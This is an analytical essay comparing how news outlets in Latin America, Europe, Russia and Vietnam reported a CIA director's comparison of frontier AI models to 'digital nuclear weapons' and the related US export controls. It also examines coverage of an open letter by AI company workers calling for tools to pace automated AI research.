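"Defines as" sounds more formal in English than *define como* does in a Spanish or Portuguese headline, where it often means little more than "describes as" or "calls". Even so, calling the models weapons is different from saying that they resemble weapons. The wording probably came from AFP, since four outlets in three countries are unlikely to have written the same headline independently in two languages. If so, the agency's headline was stronger than its own first sentence, in which Ratcliffe "compared" the models with digital nuclear weapons. Diario Las Américas ran the headline with a summary line quoting his more tentative wording, that the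 comparison "no sería descabellado" ("would not be crazy").

Gestión introduced *son* ("are"), which removed the last trace of comparison, and *alerta* ("warns"), which turned the remark into an alarm. The quotation marks and attribution show that the newspaper was not making the claim itself, but they attribute to the CIA chief a claim he had not made. "Warns" is partly justified, because comparing a technology to nuclear weapons suggests danger, but the danger in the speech was that the CIA would be too slow.

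AFP's English headline accurately uses "compares" but omits "digital", so it gives no hint that Ratcliffe may have been thinking of damage to computer systems and not of destroyed cities. It is hard to say which headline misleads more. Someone who saw only Gestión's would think the head of the CIA had classified AI models as a kind of weapon, while a reader of AFP's alone might suppose he meant that AI could kill on the scale of a nuclear war.

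### A call for more control

The most serious distortion was in Jornal de Brasília's standfirst. The paper used AFP's headline, but the line below it says that Ratcliffe "defende maior controle sobre modelos de IA" ("advocates greater control over AI models").

Ratcliffe made no such call in the prepared text, and Jornal de Brasília could not have taken the claim from the version of AFP's Portuguese text that Estado de Minas printed. An editor may have seen the English version and strengthened "tacit defense", or may have read four paragraphs about restrictions and assumed that Ratcliffe, quoted above them, was in favour. Either way, the standfirst went beyond AFP's inference that he implicitly supported what the government had already done, and presented him as openly asking for more.

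El Economista and Estado de Minas, by contrast, added almost nothing to AFP's text. El Economista's main addition was a picture it labelled as AI-generated. Neither paper mentioned that the June 12 order had applied to Mexicans and Brazilians as much as to Chinese people, or asked a local company what it had lost when the models went offline.

### Brazil and Argentina: two accounts from other sources

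The story reached the region through the Russian state broadcaster RT as well as AFP. RT en Español published its own article, *Armas nucleares digitales* (2026), whose standfirst mentioned Ratcliffe's demand for speed. The left-leaning news site Brasil 247 cited RT's Brazilian service as its source for *Chefe da CIA compara IA ofensiva a “armas nucleares digitais”* (2026).

Brasil 247 reported the comparison but applied it to "offensive AI" in its headline and to AI-based tools for cyberattack in its first sentence. Ratcliffe had referred to frontier models in general. The article does not show whether RT Brasil or Brasil 247 made the change, but its quotations seem to come from the speech as he gave it. They include his reference to "all of America's adversaries", which Bloomberg also reported, and describe adversaries stealing American advances for their own "ends and gains", where the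 prepared text has only "ends".

The narrower version is easier to defend than what Ratcliffe said. A tool built for attacking computers is fairly clearly a weapon, though one can argue about how destructive it is. The speech also offers some support for this version. Two paragraphs before the comparison, Ratcliffe warned that a country unable to protect its command-and-control systems "may find your adversaries in charge", however strong its conventional forces. This is the closest the speech comes to explaining "digital nuclear weapons", though he did not present it as an explanation.

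The change matters in practice, however. If only specialised attack tools resemble nuclear weapons, a government could restrict those and leave ordinary users of AI alone. That would not work for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, because a frontier model can be used for both attacks and ordinary work. Brasil 247's readers would not have seen that difficulty. The site then interpreted the speech as a sign that Washington sees AI as a strategic platform for intelligence, defence, espionage and cyber operations as well as an economic technology. That interpretation is reasonable, if limited, but the site placed it directly after the quotations without marking it as commentary.

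In Argentina, UNDEF reprinted an English article from the specialist website militaryai.ai. The university's bulletin added the Spanish headline about two strategic assets that require control, and a summary stating that Ratcliffe compared AI with nuclear weapons because advanced AI is a "global strategic asset". But Ratcliffe gave no reason for the comparison in June. The idea of a strategic asset comes from the militaryai.ai article, whose writer used it to describe American policy in general.

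The idea of a strategic asset was a good guess about his thinking, and it fits the explanation he gave Fox News in December. The claim that both assets "require control" has no such support from him. The word "control" also covers quite different arrangements, since for nuclear weapons it usually suggests treaties and inspections that bind several states, while for Anthropic's models it meant a licence requirement that one government imposed on one company.

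The bulletin's summary also says that Washington is tightening export controls so that adversaries cannot steal or manipulate the models. Ratcliffe did use the words "steal" and "manipulate", but he was talking about American technology in general and did not connect them to the export controls. The English article below the summary is more careful. It also reports that some observers argued the restrictions amounted to a licensing system for advanced AI without a formal framework, an objection the summary omits. An Argentine officer who read only the Spanish summary would have thought that the need for control was settled.

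## Coverage in Europe

Two European newspapers published different accounts of Ratcliffe's speech on July 2. In the Italian online newspaper Linkiesta, Bondi's (2026) *L’intelligence deve accettare il rischio tecnologico, dice il capo della Cia* ("Intelligence must accept technological risk, says the CIA chief") described how Ratcliffe planned to speed up his agency. The Romanian business daily Bursa led with the nuclear comparison in *Digital nuclear weapons*, whose headline adds that the CIA "puts artificial intelligence in the zone of extreme risks".

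Linkiesta's headline is about a risk the CIA should take, while Bursa's is about the danger of AI itself. Ratcliffe used the word "risk" only in Linkiesta's sense.

### Linkiesta

Bondi begins with an agency that wants to stop being a bureaucratic machine. He summarises Ratcliffe's message as a warning that, in the competition with China and Russia, the biggest risk is innovating too slowly. He summarises the argument well, though the two named rivals are mostly his addition. In the prepared text, Ratcliffe mentions China once, as a priority on a par with emerging technology, and Russia only in his example about drones. Otherwise he refers to "adversaries" without naming them.

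Bondi reports the comparison in the third of his eight paragraphs. He translates Ratcliffe as saying that it "non sarebbe sbagliato" ("would not be wrong") to call the models "simili ad armi nucleari digitali" ("similar to digital nuclear weapons"). This is closer to the English than AFP's Spanish and Portuguese versions, except for a small slip in which Bondi compares the models themselves to weapons, whereas Ratcliffe compared their capabilities.

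Bondi calls this description "volutamente forte" (deliberately strong). He is guessing at Ratcliffe's intention, and the hedges in Ratcliffe's sentence count somewhat against that reading. But Ratcliffe is unlikely to have compared a product to nuclear weapons by accident, and he used the comparison again in December.

Bondi also explains the comparison, which few other reporters did. He writes that Ratcliffe believes whoever makes the best use of these technologies will have a strategic advantage. Ratcliffe says something similar near the start of the speech, where the nation that best harnesses technology "will determine the global future", but he does not connect it to the nuclear comparison. Bondi put the two ideas next to each other in July, and Ratcliffe gave roughly the same explanation five months later.

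Bondi quotes the speech as Ratcliffe delivered it. For example, his quotation of Ratcliffe's refusal to wait for a risk-free approach includes the phrase "when it comes to emerging technologies", which The Record also quoted but which is missing from the prepared text. Bondi also remarks drily that the venue, a conference held by one of the CIA's long-standing suppliers, is evidence enough of the agency's new closeness to industry.

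He does not mention Anthropic or the export controls. This is fair in an account of the speech, and the American trade press also left them out. But Fable 5 had come back only the day before, and Linkiesta's readers would not have learned from the article that Washington had recently treated such a model as too sensitive for them.

### Bursa

Bursa credits AFP, and its first sentence is reasonably careful, saying that the most advanced models "can be compared to" digital nuclear weapons. It then says that the wording reflects growing concern about AI in the American intelligence services. That claim has some basis, since Ratcliffe runs one of those services, but the conversations he described were with the president's security and economic advisers, and the worries he expressed were about adversaries and the CIA's own slowness. Bursa also leaves out his call to move fast.

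Bursa makes its serious error midway through the article, where it reports Ratcliffe as saying that AI's potential impact on national security justifies "an unprecedented level of control and surveillance", including over access to advanced models. He does not say this in the prepared text. AFP's English report had only inferred a "tacit defense" of the existing controls.

Jornal de Brasília made a similar mistake in the line under its headline. Bursa's version is worse because it appears in the body of the article as a report of what Ratcliffe said, and readers have less reason to suspect there that an editor changed the wording. "Unprecedented" may have come from descriptions of the June 12 order, which really was new.

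Several smaller changes also made the speech sound more defensive or the controls more lasting:

- Bursa mentions the CIA's cyber "shield" but not its "sword". Bondi has both.
- Adversaries try to steal America's "lead" in Bursa's quotation, where Ratcliffe had "advancements". The English article probably began as a Romanian one, and the Romanian *avans* can mean a lead or an advance.
- Bursa says that Fable 5 "remains unavailable to the public". That was true when AFP sent out its story on June 30 and false by July 2.
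- OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 becomes a "new government validation mechanism", which sounds more formal than the arrangement OpenAI had described.

Despite its faults, Bursa gave its readers background that Linkiesta did not. The two papers reach much the same view of Washington. Bondi writes in Linkiesta that Washington no longer sees technological competition as only an industrial matter, and Bursa writes that Washington no longer treats advanced AI simply as a commercial product.

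### A French headline

In France, the programmers' website Developpez.com included Ratcliffe's supposed motive in its headline. The headline begins *Le directeur de la CIA place l'IA avancée au même rang que les armes nucléaires* and adds that he did so "afin de défendre" ("in order to defend") the Trump administration's decision to control the spread of the most powerful AI. This repeats AFP's inference without the word "tacit", as Lao Động did. "Au même rang" ("on the same level") is also stronger than "akin to", although the summary under the headline says that he "compared" the two.

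The summary does correctly place Ratcliffe's remarks after the restrictions on Anthropic's models and the new limits on GPT-5.6.

### The OECD's incident monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris runs an automated online database of incidents and hazards involving AI. The entry on the speech, OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons*, wrongly presents the speech as the cause of US export controls. Its full title ends with the words "Prompting US Export Controls", and its summary states that the government imposed the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 "in response" to Ratcliffe's comparison. The controls were already eighteen days old when he spoke. The entry is also dated June 29, a day before the speech.

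Each entry in the monitor collects news articles about one event under a title, a short summary and a set of labels. The labels include the industries involved and the task the AI system performs. The most important label shows whether the event is an incident, in which AI has done harm, or a hazard, in which it plausibly could. The OECD marks both the summary and the reasoning behind this label as AI-generated.

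Software could have made the mistake by treating the order of the paragraphs as the order of events. AFP's Spanish and Portuguese reports put the comparison before the background on the controls, so a program or a hurried person reading them that way would arrive at the monitor's version. The summary also mentions the CIA's adoption of quantum technology, which was prominent in Bloomberg's report, so the program may have combined articles that covered different parts of the story.

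The error matters because people use databases like this to look for patterns. Someone studying what leads governments to restrict AI could wrongly count the entry as a case in which an intelligence chief's public warning produced a legal control within days. The Amazon jailbreak report led to the order, but the entry's summary does not mention it.

The hazard label does not depend on the sequence, but the reasoning for it is also weak. It bases a credible risk of harm on what officials did and said, namely the controls and the comparison to nuclear weapons. The jailbreak would have been better evidence because it involved something a model did. The task label, "content generation", is an odd choice for models that worried the government because they can find flaws in software.

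A notice on the page warns against reporting the monitor's contents as the official views of the OECD or its members. This protects the OECD from being quoted as endorsing an entry, but it doesn't warn readers that a date may be wrong. The "AI generated" tags are more useful, but the title, which a researcher scanning a list would see first, does not have one.

### Europe's argument about access

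Many Europeans had written about the June 12 order before Ratcliffe spoke, so their coverage is another easy way to check the monitor's sequence. Most asked what it meant to depend on models that a foreign government could switch off.

By Monday, June 15, the European Commission was calling the affair another example of why the European Union needed technological autonomy, Jones (2026) reported in *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive* for the British technology site The Register. Politicians who agree on little else said similar things. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, alongside the nationalists Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. The commentary argues that American restrictions would have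 come eventually, but few people had expected sudden export controls.

The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, found the precedent more worrying than the loss of two particular models. Its note *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the order as a step towards making it normal to cut foreigners off from digital services, and recalls earlier warnings about an American "kill switch". The council presents the cut-off as a defence against hostile distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. It believes Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek almost certainly used this method to catch up with American models.

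The Council's explanation helps show why an ally might lose access along with a rival. Anyone with an account can collect a model's answers, so a government that fears copying has a reason to restrict even customers it has no other reason to distrust. Copying was not, however, the official ground for the order.

Being an ally did not seem to help much. Britain and the EU both lobbied for exemptions, according to Chandler's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (2026), and reports on June 22 indicated that the Trump administration would not grant Britain's request.

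Szczepanski (2026), in *Fable 5*, an article for the French outlet Electron Libre, called the timing "almost cruel" because the Commission had presented a package on technological sovereignty only days earlier. She wrote that Europe had plenty of strategies, plans and speeches but lacked the technology that would free it from decisions made elsewhere. This is a strong objection to much of the June commentary, including the European AI Forum's (2026) demand for an immediate "AI Sovereignty Summit". The Forum admitted that Europe was not developing frontier models at the scale it needed or building infrastructure fast enough, and a summit would not quickly change either.

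*Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank that works on relations between the United States and Europe, argues more narrowly that cyber defenders need a fallback because Washington can cut off access on its own. It also notes that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and that American export controls cannot reach them. The obvious choice for a European company that wants an immediate substitute may therefore be a Chinese model, which would replace dependence on the United States with dependence on China.

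The European AI Forum had compared AI models to weapons before Ratcliffe did, saying that a US government had for the first time treated them as export-controlled goods "comparable to weapons or strategic raw materials". The Forum was describing the legal treatment of the models rather than, like Ratcliffe, what they can do. His remark would still have been useful to the Forum, because Europeans have more reason to expect another cut-off if senior officials in Washington liken frontier models to nuclear weapons.

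Neither Linkiesta nor Bursa drew that connection, and the headline and summary on Developpez.com present the controls as a matter of American policy. Timing is probably part of the reason, because Fable 5 was available again by the time the articles appeared and the most obvious European grievance had gone. The reports also came from a speech to American suppliers or from a news agency with customers worldwide, so an editor would have had to add the European angle.

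The remark seems to have attracted very little attention in Germany, although the broadcaster DW reported the end of the controls. It also seems to have attracted little attention in Ukraine, even though Ratcliffe talked about the war there.

When Ratcliffe repeated the comparison in December, the Greek site Enikos explained that he meant the strategic power a country gains from the technology, not real nuclear weapons run by AI. Its headline was less careful, quoting him as saying that the winner of the technology race will "dominate" tomorrow's world, whereas in the article he says "lead". The article also reports that the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had warned of potentially catastrophic consequences if AI develops unchecked, which is closer to the view that Bursa had attributed to Ratcliffe in July.

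## Coverage in Russia and Vietnam

Russian and Vietnamese outlets mostly relied on the same two Western accounts as the rest of the world. RT and the Russian technology site CNews credited Bloomberg, while the Russian site SecurityLab and the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên credited AFP. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, seems to have written its own version, which added a condition that changed the meaning of Ratcliffe's comparison.

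Neither government seems to have responded to the speech in a way that made news. The articles show what these outlets told their readers about the speech, but they are poor evidence of what either government thought of it.

### Sputnik's added condition

Sputnik belongs to Rossiya Segodnya, a Russian state-owned media group, and publishes for foreign audiences. Its Chinese-language service ran a five-paragraph item from Washington, *美国中情局局长：白宫将人工智能视为数字核武器* ("CIA director: the White House regards artificial intelligence as a digital nuclear weapon") (2026).

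Ratcliffe did not mention a White House position. He described conversations with the president's national-security and economic advisers, some of whom presumably work in the White House, so the headline has some basis. But several advisers finding a phrase apt does not make it the government's view. Sputnik's first sentence goes further, attributing the comparison to the "US authorities" in general.

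The quotation is weaker than the headline. Sputnik's Chinese version quotes Ratcliffe as saying that *if these capabilities are used improperly*, they could be called comparable to digital nuclear weapons. That condition is not in the prepared text or in The Record's quotation from the speech as delivered.

The condition was probably a translation mistake. Ratcliffe meant that the description would not be misplaced. A translator who thought "misplaced" referred to the capabilities could easily have translated it as 使用不当 ("improperly used"). Ratcliffe's apparent pause, "It would be… not misplaced", may have made the sentence harder to follow.

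The condition in Sputnik's version makes the remark easier to defend, because the same model can help repair software as well as attack it. But it makes the remark sound more like a plea for responsible use, whereas Ratcliffe's comparison was about what the models can do, whoever uses them.

Another phrase changed in translation, from a warning about rivals to a boast about American strength. Ratcliffe said that the worldwide advancement of AI would "raise the stakes" in America's competition with its adversaries. Sputnik's Chinese text says that the CIA's adoption of AI has increased the 筹码 the United States holds when it competes with other countries. The word can mean gambling chips, but in this sentence it suggests bargaining power.

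Sputnik also credited a new CIA department with helping to cut the time for adopting technology from three years to six months. In Ratcliffe's prepared text, that cut is a target of the purchasing reforms, not of the Office of Corporate Partnerships, which is most likely the department Sputnik meant.

The item says very little about China, even though it is in Chinese. It leaves out Ratcliffe's statement that emerging technology ranked with China as the CIA's top priority, and his complaint that adversaries steal American advances. The item is short, so there may not have been room for them. It ends with his claim that the country that makes the best use of technology will determine the world's future, which is close to how he explained the comparison in December.

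Sputnik's quotation also mentions the president's "other" advisers and describes a continuing discussion, as does the longer quotation reprinted by Argentina's defence university. If Sputnik's writer was working from the speech itself, the match makes it more likely that Ratcliffe departed from his prepared text at those points.

### RT's emphasis on speed

RT is a state-funded broadcaster that, like Sputnik, addresses audiences abroad. RT en Español's July 1 headline presents "digital nuclear weapons" as how the CIA "evalúa" (assesses) the progress of AI. This makes the phrase sound like the agency's own finding, although Ratcliffe had presented it as something that came up among the president's advisers.

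The article keeps the comparison, with "comparables a" ("comparable to"), but applies it to "AI tools" instead of frontier models and omits "not misplaced". It also relies on the Bloomberg sentence, reprinted in Insurance Journal, that joins two of Ratcliffe's remarks. RT then wrote that "las nuevas armas" ("the new weapons") were redefining conflict, which turned the figure of speech into a class of weapons already in use. In its standfirst, RT more accurately wrote that new *technologies* were redefining conflicts.

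RT conveyed the main argument of the speech better than the outlets that relied on AFP. It bolded the words about the United States having to act quickly and about its rivalry with adversaries. It did not mention Anthropic or the export controls.

The article also embeds the CIA's post on X about the speech. The agency advertised "major moves in CIA's tech revolution" and listed quicker acquisitions, broad AI adoption, easier access for companies and a new directorate. The post does not mention nuclear weapons. The CIA's press office, like the American trade press, evidently thought the reorganisation was the main news.

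Unlike most other accounts, RT mentioned that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, had warned in June that cyberwarfare could become a critical threat within months. Sputnik linked to its own story about the warning. Ratcliffe did not refer to the warning, but it supports the idea that "digital" referred to cyberattacks and shows that American officials and their allies were already worried about AI's effect on hacking.

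Sputnik, RT and SecurityLab all left out the passage of the speech that concerned Russia most directly. In it, Ratcliffe cited an estimate that a Russian recruit who reaches the battlefield in Ukraine survives 20 to 35 minutes on average, largely because of drones. RT and SecurityLab took their accounts from news agencies, so their writers may not have seen this passage. That explanation is less convincing for Sputnik, which quoted from several parts of the speech.

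### The Russian technology press

The two accounts on Russian technology sites, written for people who work with computers, differ sharply. CNews's *Глава ЦРУ сравнил искусственный интеллект с ядерным оружием* ("CIA head compared artificial intelligence with nuclear weapons", 2026) treated the speech largely as news about the CIA and American technology companies. The summary below the headline describes Ratcliffe's praise for American companies and his invitations to Elon Musk and the heads of Amazon, Google and Dell.

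CNews repeated Bloomberg's joined sentence almost unchanged. It also wrote that AI has a potential comparable to that of nuclear weapons and is "already" changing the character of modern conflicts. However, it translated "raise the stakes" correctly. The article's promotional picture shows Ivy Mike, the American hydrogen bomb test of 1952. CNews had already dropped the word "digital" from the headline, and the picture makes it even harder to guess that Ratcliffe may have meant damage to computer systems.

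The cybersecurity news site SecurityLab has links to the Russian security company Positive Technologies, whose research lab has its own section there. SecurityLab's *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* (2026) was much more critical of Washington than anything in RT's or Sputnik's coverage. SecurityLab wrote in the headline that neural networks had been equated with the atomic bomb, and offered to explain what American intelligence "is really afraid of". It added in the line beneath that the US authorities had thought up "a radical way to subordinate civilian developers".

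The article under these lines is calmer. Alexander Antipov, its author, mostly summarised AFP's report and added some updates and remarks of his own. Several of the claims about Ratcliffe do not match the speech:

| Claim in SecurityLab | What the prepared text supports |
|---|---|
| Ratcliffe "directly" compared the models' capabilities with digital nuclear weapons | The comparison, but he hedged it |
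| The intelligence services rank the tracking of new technology alongside China | The ranking, though he was talking about using technology as well as tracking it |
| They do so because frontier models already affect national and economic security | Not the reason: he says he set this priority when he became director, long before Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| The restrictions on Anthropic gave rise to his position | Nothing: he does not mention Anthropic |
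| He linked strict control with the risk that others would steal American technology | The risk of theft, but not the link to controls |
| He described a reorganisation around cybersecurity and protecting infrastructure | Much of this, along with purchasing reforms |
| The US authorities have found a way to subordinate civilian developers | Nothing: he describes companies as partners and suppliers |

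The claim about theft is the most misleading because SecurityLab attributes the connection to Ratcliffe himself. Elsewhere the article says more carefully that he "in effect" supported the administration's hard line, which is close to AFP's "tacit defense". SecurityLab also says the controls led to the speech, the reverse of the OECD monitor's mistaken claim that the speech led to the controls. SecurityLab's order is at least possible, but Ratcliffe did not give the controls as a reason.

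SecurityLab was also more up to date than some European coverage. On July 2, it reported, with a link to Anthropic's announcement, that Fable 5 had become available again the day before, while Bursa was still describing the model as unavailable.

### Licensing and the Chinese alternative

The claim about subordinating developers goes well beyond the criticism in the article itself. SecurityLab reports that unnamed critics regard the restrictions as de facto licensing of advanced AI systems, and that the authorities have explained few details. The English article reprinted by Argentina's defence university contains much the same objection, so the objection probably came from AFP.

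"De facto licensing" describes OpenAI's case fairly well, since the company limited GPT-5.6 merely because the government asked. SecurityLab and Thanh Niên both report that OpenAI had also agreed to let the government vet customers one by one. A company in that position acts much as if it needed a licence, but without the published rules or right of appeal that a licensing law might provide.

For Anthropic, the phrase is partly too weak, because the June 12 letter actually required a licence, though only for foreigners' access. The complaint about missing details is easier to support, because members of Congress from both parties had asked the Commerce Department similar questions.

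None of this shows that Washington wanted to subordinate civilian developers. It may only have wanted to keep a dangerous capability away from hostile states, and it withdrew the order after Anthropic fixed the fault and agreed to further commitments. SecurityLab's article does not mention Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which would have been better evidence because the government was trying to overrule the company's limits on military use.

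SecurityLab also doubted that the limits on GPT-5.6 would help American national security, because the Chinese company Zhipu AI had recently released its GLM-5.2 model. If a hostile government can use a Chinese model for the same purpose, refusing it an American one achieves little, and the American company loses customers.

The argument depends on how close GLM-5.2 comes to GPT-5.6 at the tasks that worried the government, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. SecurityLab does not compare the two models. The German Marshall Fund's point that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does gives the argument some support, but the tasks they cannot do may include the hardest and most dangerous ones. Restrictions could also make it harder for a rival to train its own model on an American model's answers.

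A strong Chinese model such as GLM-5.2 is more of a problem for the restrictions than for Ratcliffe's comparison. It would have helped him argue that the CIA had to hurry.

### Four Vietnamese newspapers

At least three Vietnamese newspapers had published the story by early afternoon on July 1, Hanoi time. Vietnam does not allow private newspapers, so all have official owners. Lao Động ("Labour"), which also covered the speech, is the newspaper of the official trade union federation. Official youth organisations founded Thanh Niên and Tuổi Trẻ. The four articles look like ordinary international news, and none of them states Vietnamese policy.

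Most of the headlines presented Ratcliffe's remark as a comparison. Văn Khoa (2026), in *Giám đốc CIA ví AI tiên tiến nhất như vũ khí hạt nhân*, wrote for Thanh Niên that the CIA director "likens" the most advanced AI to nuclear weapons. Tuổi Trẻ's *Giám đốc CIA ví AI như vũ khí hạt nhân* (2026) uses the same verb, *ví*, but refers to AI in general in its headline and to the leading AI systems in its summary. Both headlines omit "digital", as does AFP's English headline.

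Dân trí's *Giám đốc CIA cảnh báo về "vũ khí hạt nhân trong thế giới số"* (2026) keeps the digital element but has Ratcliffe warning of "nuclear weapons in the digital world", a paraphrase that the headline puts in quotation marks. The wording could suggest a warning about real nuclear weapons in a world of computers, but the summary below the headline makes clear that he compared the capabilities of the most advanced models with nuclear weapons.

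Văn Khoa's translation of the main quotation is one of the better ones in any language. It says that comparing the models' capabilities to digital nuclear weapons "sẽ không sai" ("would not be wrong"). This is close to "not misplaced" and to Bondi's Italian, and stronger than "not crazy" in AFP's Spanish and Portuguese reports.

He also kept the word "tacit", writing that the remark "được cho là ngầm bảo vệ" (roughly, "is thought to tacitly defend") the administration's hard line. The extra hedge makes the claim more cautious, but it also suggests that a number of observers had reached this conclusion, though he credits only one news agency. He later describes Ratcliffe as "following the US government's line" in naming emerging technology as a priority, but in the speech Ratcliffe presents it as a priority he set himself.

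Văn Khoa, Tuổi Trẻ and SecurityLab all describe the priority as *tracking* technology, a word that probably came from AFP. It makes the CIA sound like an observer, but Ratcliffe spent most of his speech on how the agency buys and uses technology.

Văn Khoa's article also reported that comparing advanced AI to nuclear weapons had become more common in American national-security circles in the preceding months, and that several research institutes had described a technological "arms race" between the United States and China and Russia. SecurityLab gave the same background but called the race a "technological rivalry of a new level". The Vietnamese version suggested more clearly that Ratcliffe was repeating an idea already in circulation.

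### Lao Động on the end of the controls

Thanh Hà's article in Lao Động states AFP's inference more definitely. On the newspaper's English page, Ratcliffe compares the models to nuclear weapons, "thereby defending" the administration's policy of controlling their release. The page reads like a machine translation, with stray quotation marks and OpenAI described as Anthropic's "opponent", so the English version, rather than the Vietnamese original, may have dropped AFP's word "tacit".

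The same caution applies to the quotation. On the English page, Ratcliffe says that it "would not be an exaggeration" to consider the models' capabilities "as digital nuclear weapons". This wording has him defending the strength of the description, whereas he defended it as fitting. The page also replaces "akin to" with "as", which turns a comparison with weapons into a claim that the capabilities are weapons.

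Despite these faults, the article is the most informative Vietnamese account of the controls. It explains that Washington acted after discovering loopholes in the safeguards against abuse, which Văn Khoa's background on the order omits. It cites Lutnick's letter of June 26, in which he confirmed that Anthropic had worked with the government on the risks. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote on X that day that he did not think the process for releasing GPT-5.6 was "optimal", in the English page's wording.

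Some of Lao Động's details are less reliable. The newspaper says that Washington "asked" Anthropic to stop providing the models, which understates a legal order. The Vietnamese word was probably *yêu cầu*, which can mean "request" or "require". Lao Động then says that OpenAI, like Anthropic, complied with Washington's "requirements", although OpenAI had received only a request. It also reports that Anthropic would soon restore global access to both models, but Mythos 5 remained limited to selected partners.

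Lao Động reported that the government had lifted the controls on the day of the speech. That timing gives readers a reason to doubt the article's first sentence, but Thanh Hà mentions it several paragraphs later and does not comment on the tension.

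## The letter from more than 1,300 AI workers

On July 28, four weeks after Ratcliffe's speech, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to help build tools that could control how fast AI develops. More than 1,100 people had signed by that evening and more than 1,300 by August 2. Ratcliffe had called the pace of technological change "astonishing" and concluded that the CIA should hurry, but the signatories, also struck by the pace, concluded that the world needed a way to slow it.

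### What the signatories asked for

The signatories write that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems taking over the work of designing, testing and training new ones. Each generation of AI could then help build the next faster than people could alone, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The signatories admit that the effect is "hard to predict", but see "a real risk" that AI will improve too quickly for anyone to understand or control the results.

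Anthropic had published some evidence for this in June. Its models were writing more than 80% of the new code in its codebase, up from low single digits a year earlier, according to The Signal's *Buying time* (2026). Writing code is only part of research, though, and someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running.

According to the letter's second paragraph, society may need "the option to buy time" to improve security and oversight, but competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone might be safer if all the companies slowed down together, but each of them gains by carrying on, whatever the others do. Promises to slow down do little unless the companies can check that their rivals are keeping them.

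The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not propose a pause, a speed limit or a law, or describe the tools. The Signal attributes three requests to them: a way to measure how fast automated development is accelerating, a way to verify that a company or country has slowed down, and an agreement that would make everyone slow down together. These requests are not in the letter, though they are a sensible guess at what pacing would require. *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), from the Moroccan news site Le360, also adds a recommendation to support AI safety research.

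In her Fortune report *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) called the letter's language "notably careful and slightly vague". The vagueness probably helped it attract so many people from rival companies, because those who wanted to stop AI development the next day could sign it alongside those who hoped nobody would ever need the tools.

### Who signed

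According to The Signal, the organisers checked every signature against a corporate email address, so all the signatories should have been working at an AI company at the time. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, backed the letter.

Some of the signatories hold senior positions. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, as did Anca Dragan, who leads work on AI safety at Google, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, two founders of OpenAI who had since left for other companies, also signed. Many reports mention only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but Le360 also lists Microsoft, xAI, the French company Mistral AI and Amazon, which hosted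 Ratcliffe in June.

Reports give different totals because people kept signing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gave 1,134 on the evening of July 28. The letter's page showed 1,171 the next day, and Le360 found 1,273 verified names on July 30. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) recorded 1,324 by August 2. "More than 1,000", "more than 1,200" and "more than 1,300" were therefore all correct when reporters wrote them. None of these totals measures the share of AI researchers who agreed, since companies such as Microsoft and Amazon employ many people who did not sign.

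Some headlines also made the letter sound more like a staff revolt than it was. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in Congress on July 29 that his company had helped to shape its wording, and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, with different emphases. OpenAI's statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, places the need for pacing "at some point in the future" and says the company hopes to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic welcomed broad agreement on the need for tools to pace AI, "including the ability to slow it, so society can prepare".

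Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not immediately reply. On the day his chief scientist's signature became public, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the talk at rival companies was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

### A slowdown now, or the means for one later

Several news organisations wrongly reported that the signatories wanted AI to slow down immediately. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire report run by the Los Angeles television station, makes this mistake in its headline and first sentence, which says the signatories are urging the US government to slow the pace of AI so that safety measures can catch up. The second sentence describes the actual request accurately but doesn't point out the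 difference.

The Orlando station WFTV used a similar headline, *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026). So did the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, whose *Over 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and Meta* described the workers as petitioning Washington "to slow down AI automation". Notebookcheck headlined its article *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, but the summary just below correctly says that the staff want tools that would make a slowdown possible "if necessary".

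Other headlines were more accurate. SiliconANGLE's "new tools that can slow" development and The Next Web's "a way to slow AI down" are both close to the letter. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses the international part of the request, which most headlines omit. Its article also states that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The regulatory news service MLex kept the signatories' word in *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*. This is safe but not very informative, because a reader new to the subject could still take "pacing" to mean slowing down at once.

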